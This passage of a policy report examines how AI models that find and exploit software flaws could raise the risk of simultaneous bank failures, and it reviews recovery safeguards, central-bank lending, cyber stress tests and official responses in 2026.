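On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint notice from the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

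According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings rattled markets that week. News of a flaw in a shared component can evidently affect confidence before anyone announces an attack. A fall in prices is still much milder than a bank run, and customers who fear that every bank has the same weakness gain little by moving their money between banks.

### What defenders gain

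AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws before attackers use them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the Mythos Preview model for this purpose. According to Adrian and colleagues, the project began with 12 founding partners, $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, said the newest AI models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

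Epoch AI is unsure how much of this increase came from the model's abilities, because the project also spent much more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

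The model was clearly better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on a combined measure of about fifteen tests, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This ability is useful to attackers, but it also helps defenders. If a model can show which flaws are exploitable, defenders can avoid investigating false alarms and decide what to repair first.

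Software makers are repairing more flaws. In early November, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said that big suppliers were fixing hundreds in a single update and that the developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the increase in AI-assisted attacks.

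A patch protects a bank only after the bank installs it. If 150 patches arrive each month and a bank can test only 100, it will have a backlog of 300 after six months, or three months' work. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patches to find the flaws in the old software. Finding more flaws can therefore make a bank that is slow to install patches less safe, even as the software improves.

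Patching in a hurry is also risky, as CrowdStrike's faulty update and the euro area's payment outages in the summer of 2026 showed. A bank that installs every patch immediately reduces the risk of an attack but increases the risk of an accident. The May article also recommends using AI to find flaws before software goes on sale, which avoids this trade-off because customers don't have to patch flaws that were fixed before release.

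Officials disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. This is plausible for banks, because a bank that lets an AI agent change its payment system risks causing the outage it wants to prevent, while an attacker loses little if an agent breaks something.

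In its annual report, published in November, the NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. It says they will have to invest to do so. The two views are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders catch up later, but a bank could suffer considerable harm in the meantime.

### How much more likely a joint failure becomes

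Neither the May article nor the June paper estimates how much AI raises the probability of simultaneous failures or the size of the resulting losses. The available measures mostly track what models can do, and the probability of simultaneous failures does not rise in proportion to that capability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its November 2025 estimate.

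The NCSC's one forecast about attacks themselves is that criminals or others are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. A single such attack would fulfil it, so the forecast doesn't show how often many banks might fail together.

The ten banks with shared payment software show what an estimate would need. Their software had a 0.5 percent chance each year of failing everywhere at once. Suppose this risk comes entirely from attacks and is the product of three probabilities: a 5 percent chance that someone finds a sufficiently serious flaw, a 20 percent chance that attackers use it before the banks repair it, and a 50 percent chance that the attack works. Now suppose AI makes finding such a flaw four times as likely.

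| | Somebody finds a flaw | Attackers use it before the repair | Attack works | Joint failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 5% | 20% | 50% | Once in 200 years |
| AI speeds up both sides equally | 20% | 20% | 50% | Once in 50 years |
| AI helps attackers more | 20% | 40% | 50% | Once in 25 years |
| AI helps defenders more | 20% | 4% | 50% | Once in 250 years |

In this invented example, better tools for finding flaws could make a joint failure eight times as likely or slightly less likely, depending on who acts first. Evidence since April points to a higher short-term risk, because models have improved very quickly and many organisations still leave known flaws unrepaired. In the longer term, the risk could fall if defenders remove old flaws faster than new software adds them.

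## What could interrupt the chain, and how it has been tested

Banks and authorities have safeguards against each step from a cyber incident to a financial crisis. Many of these safeguards rely on something that the same attack could disable, such as the bank's network or records.

| Step | Safeguard | What could defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A break-in spreads through a bank | Network segmentation, fast recovery | Stolen logins, untested recovery plans |
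| Nobody can tell whether the bank is solvent | Protected backups | Tampering that began before the oldest copy |
| Customers withdraw their money | Deposit insurance, central-bank lending | Large uninsured deposits, a borrower whose systems are down |
| Missing payments leave other banks short | Longer settlement hours, manual payments | More payments than staff can enter |

### Limiting the damage inside a bank

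Network segmentation divides a bank's computers into sections and restricts traffic between them. Suppose a bank has 1,000 computers in ten sections of 100, and an attacker takes over one machine. The attacker might reach all 1,000 without segmentation, but at first only the 100 in that machine's section with it. If the attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting into each of the other nine sections, the attacker would reach 190 computers on average.

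In its May article, the IMF described controls of this kind as costly and complex but among the most effective ways to contain AI-enabled attacks. These controls work less well against an intruder with a valid login. Adrian and colleagues note that the vast majority of recently detected attacks used no malware and moved through authorised pathways. They therefore also recommend "zero-trust" approaches, in which the network checks every request, including those from inside.

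Shared security standards have had some success. After the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, SWIFT introduced security controls for the banks that use its messaging network. The 2024 version has 32 controls, 25 of them mandatory. Barbosa and colleagues report that attacks using fraudulent SWIFT messages have been less successful since 2019. They take this as a sign that the controls work, though thieves may also have moved on to easier targets.

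Fast recovery gives customers less time to leave. Under international guidance, payment, clearing and settlement systems should be running again within two hours, even after an extreme attack. Barbosa and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which operators of 37 of these systems, from 29 jurisdictions, assessed their own preparedness. Some had no plan that would meet the two-hour target, and many did not test their cyber resilience to the required standard. Participation was voluntary, so systems outside the review may be less prepared.

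Protected backups address doubts about solvency by letting a bank restore the previous night's balances and show what it owns and owes. They are copies of the bank's records that stay disconnected from the main network and that nobody can alter, even with an administrator's password. A bank with one clean copy a night has to reconstruct at most a day of transactions, partly from the records of the payment systems it used. But a bank that has never practised restoring its backup cannot be sure that it works, as the ECB learned when TARGET2's backup site failed to start in 2020.

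### Getting cash to the right bank

Deposit insurance gives insured customers less reason to run, but it does little to reassure a company with $20 million in its account and wages to pay tomorrow.

Central-bank lending can cover withdrawals of any size, but it has several steps:

1. The bank identifies loans or bonds that it can offer as collateral.
2. The central bank checks that the bank owns them and estimates their value.
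3. The bank pledges or transfers them.
4. The central bank credits the bank's reserve account.
5. The bank sends the money to its customers and to other banks.

A bank with a scrambled loan ledger cannot borrow because it cannot show which loans it owns. If only its payment software is down, it can borrow but cannot use the money to pay anyone.

In the earlier example of three banks that owe each other 100, the attacked bank A had reserves of 60 that it could not send. Lending it another 100 would only have raised its idle balance to 160. The loan of 80 to bank B helped because B's systems were working. A central bank may therefore do more good by lending to the banks that were expecting payments from an attacked bank than by lending to the attacked bank itself.

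A bank can prepare by pledging collateral while its systems still work, so the central bank can check and value it in advance. If they fail, the bank then needs only a secure way to request the money. This does not help if the central bank doubts that the bank is solvent, since central banks generally try not to lend to insolvent banks. Barbosa and colleagues recommended in 2024 that central banks account for cyber risk in their emergency liquidity plans, and Adrian and colleagues repeated the advice in June.

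Longer settlement hours and manual procedures help when a bank has the cash but its usual connection is down. Both helped in the attack on the Fedwire supplier, but capacity is severely limited. If a central bank has 20 phone lines, each handling six calls an hour with three payments per call, staff can take 3,600 payments in ten hours. That is a small fraction of a normal day's traffic in the euro area's systems, so banks would have to agree on which payments to send first.

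Shops and households have even fewer alternatives. *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat* (Tronco, 2026) describes a December survey of 25 central banks by the research group OMFIF and Giesecke+Devrient, a security technology company. Asked what would happen if the biggest payment provider in their country went down for a day, more than 70 percent rated the danger to financial stability as critical or significant. But 92 percent said offline payments were unavailable or existed only in limited or proprietary forms.

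Some services marketed as offline only record a purchase without a connection and must go online later to settle it. With truly offline payments, a customer could spend the same money twice before any bank noticed. The survey is small, and Giesecke+Devrient has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes payment technology. Still, the respondents are the institutions that would have to manage an outage.

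### Why banks may spend too little on security

The IMF argues for public action on the grounds that a bank does not bear the full cost of its own failure. Barbosa et al. and Adrian et al. both credit this argument to Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson (2017) and to Kashyap and Wetherilt (2019).

Suppose an outage would cost a bank $20 million and cost other banks and customers $180 million. A security upgrade costs $3 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of an outage from 10 to 5 percent. The upgrade saves the bank an average of $1 million a year (5 percent of $20 million), which is less than it costs. It saves everyone together an average of $10 million a year, so it is worth buying for the financial system as a whole. A rule requiring the upgrade would leave the bank an average of $2 million a year worse off but save other banks and customers an average of $9 million a year.

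Sharing information has the same problem. A bank that tells its rivals how attackers got in may save them from the same attack but risks its own reputation. Banks that share a supplier also have little reason to inspect it closely, since each pays the full cost of its own inspection while all benefit from any improvement.

The argument implies that private spending on security is likely to be too low, but it does not show by how much. Nor does it mean that banks neglect security. Barbosa and colleagues cite a press report that JPMorgan Chase spends $15 billion a year on technology and employs 62,000 technologists, many of whom work on cybersecurity. They also acknowledge that the absence of a systemic attack so far suggests that financial firms' security may have been good enough for past threats.

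Public action can also weaken banks' incentives to prepare for attacks. If a central bank always lent on easy terms after an attack, a bank would lose less by neglecting its backups. Barbosa and colleagues warn of a related risk, that insurance covering ransomware could make ransoms easier to pay and so make attacks more attractive.

They also found that firms in countries with weaker cyber legislation were more likely to suffer an incident, after allowing for differences between firms. This finding gives only modest support for regulation, because countries with strong cyber laws may also have better policing or more security specialists.

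### What cyber stress tests have measured

An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank would have enough capital after a severe recession, while a cyber stress test usually checks whether it could keep its critical services running or restore them.

The ECB's 2024 test covered 109 banks that it supervises directly. In its scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems, and supervisors visited them.

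The ECB reported in July 2024 that banks had response and recovery frameworks but still needed to improve in some areas. It wanted them to plan for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery targets, assess their dependence on outside technology suppliers and estimate direct and indirect losses properly. A bank needs those loss estimates to work out how much capital it would have left after an attack. The ECB's findings were mainly qualitative and did not directly change how much capital it expects banks to hold.

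In 2022, the Bank of England tested whether firms could complete payments by the end of the day they were due if an incident corrupted data in retail payments. The Bank recognised that rushing to meet this deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it. If a bank's records are wrong, sending payments on time may spread the errors to other banks.

Both tests were mainly about service and recovery. Neither set a limit on how much in deposits or capital a bank could lose during the outage and still pass, so they provide little evidence on the funding and solvency steps in the IMF's argument. In June, Adrian and colleagues asked authorities to run exercises that still test containment and recovery but also simulate liquidity, capital, margin calls and fire sales.

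The small bank from the start of the report, with 15 in liquid assets and 10 in capital, shows why the combination matters. Suppose an attack disables its app and cards, but companies can still make large transfers and withdraw 6 a day. The bank plans to restore everything within three days.

| | Recovery in two days | Recovery in three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawals | 12 | 18 |
| Liquid assets left, no repair costs | 3 | Short by 3 |
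| Liquid assets left, repairs cost 4 | Short by 1 | Short by 7 |

The bank would pass a test of recovery time alone if it was back on the third day, as planned, but by then it would already be 3 short, even with no repair costs. It would also pass a test of direct losses alone, because repairs costing 4 would leave it with 6 in capital. Only a test that includes the outage, the withdrawals and the loss would show that the bank needs either a faster recovery or a reliable way to borrow.

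Researchers have modelled missing payments, direct losses and deposit outflows separately. Their models start from different events, so adding up the results would not test the three together.

The IMF has continued to press for broader exercises since the May article. In July, Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, called for system-wide exercises with AI-enabled attacks and for contingency plans for correlated outages. He says Japanese authorities have worked with major institutions to assess their preparedness for AI-driven cyber risks, but gives no results. According to Adrian and colleagues, the Financial Stability Board's 2026 work programme includes reviews of national cyber resilience frameworks. Such reviews are useful for examining rules and preparations, but they do not show how banks would cope with an actual outage.

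### Gaps in emerging and developing economies

The IMF surveyed central banks and supervisors in 74 emerging and developing economies in 2021 and again in 2023. Barbosa and colleagues report these results from the second round:

| Safeguard | Share of economies |
| --- | --- |
| Supervisors require regular cybersecurity tests | 72% |
| Specialised unit for supervising cyber risk | 50% |
| Regime for reporting cyber incidents | 49% |
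| Cyber strategy for the country and its financial sector | 47% |
| Financial firms systematically share information on threats | 28% |
| Cyber risk included in stress tests | 27% |
| Map of technological and service connections between institutions | 8% |

About 20 of the 74 economies included cyber risk in their stress tests, and about six had a map. The much higher figure for regular testing, 72 percent, covers checks such as scanning for flaws or hiring experts to attempt a break-in. These can reveal whether an attacker could get in, but not what would happen to deposits and payments afterwards. Supervisors actively managed such tests in only 22 percent of the economies.

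The IMF combined the answers into an index from 0 to 5, where 5 is comparable to the United States. The average rose only from 2.8 in 2021 to 3 in 2023, and more than a fifth of the economies scored below 2. Meanwhile, the share reporting that several or most of their financial institutions were moving to the cloud rose from 27 to 38 percent. Dependence on shared providers was therefore growing, and most of these countries had not mapped it. The survey predates the newest AI models, and some of these countries will have made progress since.

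Adrian and colleagues give several reasons why these economies may be more exposed. Their banks use the same global software as banks in rich countries but have less money and fewer specialists to protect it. They may install patches late, even when suppliers issue them promptly. They also rely more on outside providers, have more single points of failure and have less access to the best defensive AI tools.

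Barbosa and colleagues, however, found that financial institutions in advanced economies, particularly the United States, had suffered more reported incidents. About half of the surveyed economies had no reporting regime, so many of their incidents may never have entered the data. Attackers have also had more to steal in rich countries, but if AI makes each attack cheaper, smaller banks in poorer countries become more worthwhile targets.

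### Official responses since May 2026

In July, two months after the IMF's warning, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning about cyber risks from frontier AI, having rated systemic cyber risk "severe", as Tronco reports.

At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that frontier AI may materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. According to Martin, Bailey told financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", the scenario at the centre of the May article. In a press release, the FSB (2026) added that authorities should support the safe release of AI models and that financial institutions should make sure they can recover.

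A month later, Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, went further and called for an AI "kill switch", according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability", and described the UK financial system as resilient.

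Morina (2026) reports in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* that in October security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline. Going offline may prevent a break-in at a bank, but it also cuts off access, which could drive customers away.

Binding rules have changed more slowly than the warnings. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has imposed requirements on financial firms since January 2025. Adrian wrote in July that several authorities, including the ECB and the Bank of England, had expanded their resilience frameworks to cover critical outside suppliers such as cloud and AI companies. These expansions respond directly to the risk of common-mode failure.

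The IMF returned to the subject in October, but its summary of the *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) does not estimate cyber losses, deposit withdrawals or the capital that banks would lose in an attack. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in more than 70 percent of cases so far in 2026, more than double the share in 2021, software providers had almost no time to patch a flaw before attackers exploited it. This helps show that attackers have become faster, but it does not measure the effect on banks. The report's two analytical chapters are about hedge funds and tokenization (recording assets as digital tokens), so neither is a successor to the 2024 chapter on cyber risk.

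None of these officials called the IMF's warning overstated. Their agreement gives the warning some support, but they rely on much of the same evidence, and officials have more to lose by missing a crisis than by warning of one that never happens.

The best argument for less alarm is the IMF's own finding that deposit outflows after past attacks were modest. According to Xinhua's *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026), the October report says that cyberattacks and the other two risks it highlights would not necessarily threaten financial stability by themselves, but could become systemic if weaknesses in financial markets amplified them. Among outside experts, Duffie and Younger come closest to disagreeing with the IMF, but their reassuring conclusion about the largest US banks dates from 2019, and they did not model an attack that hit many banks at once.
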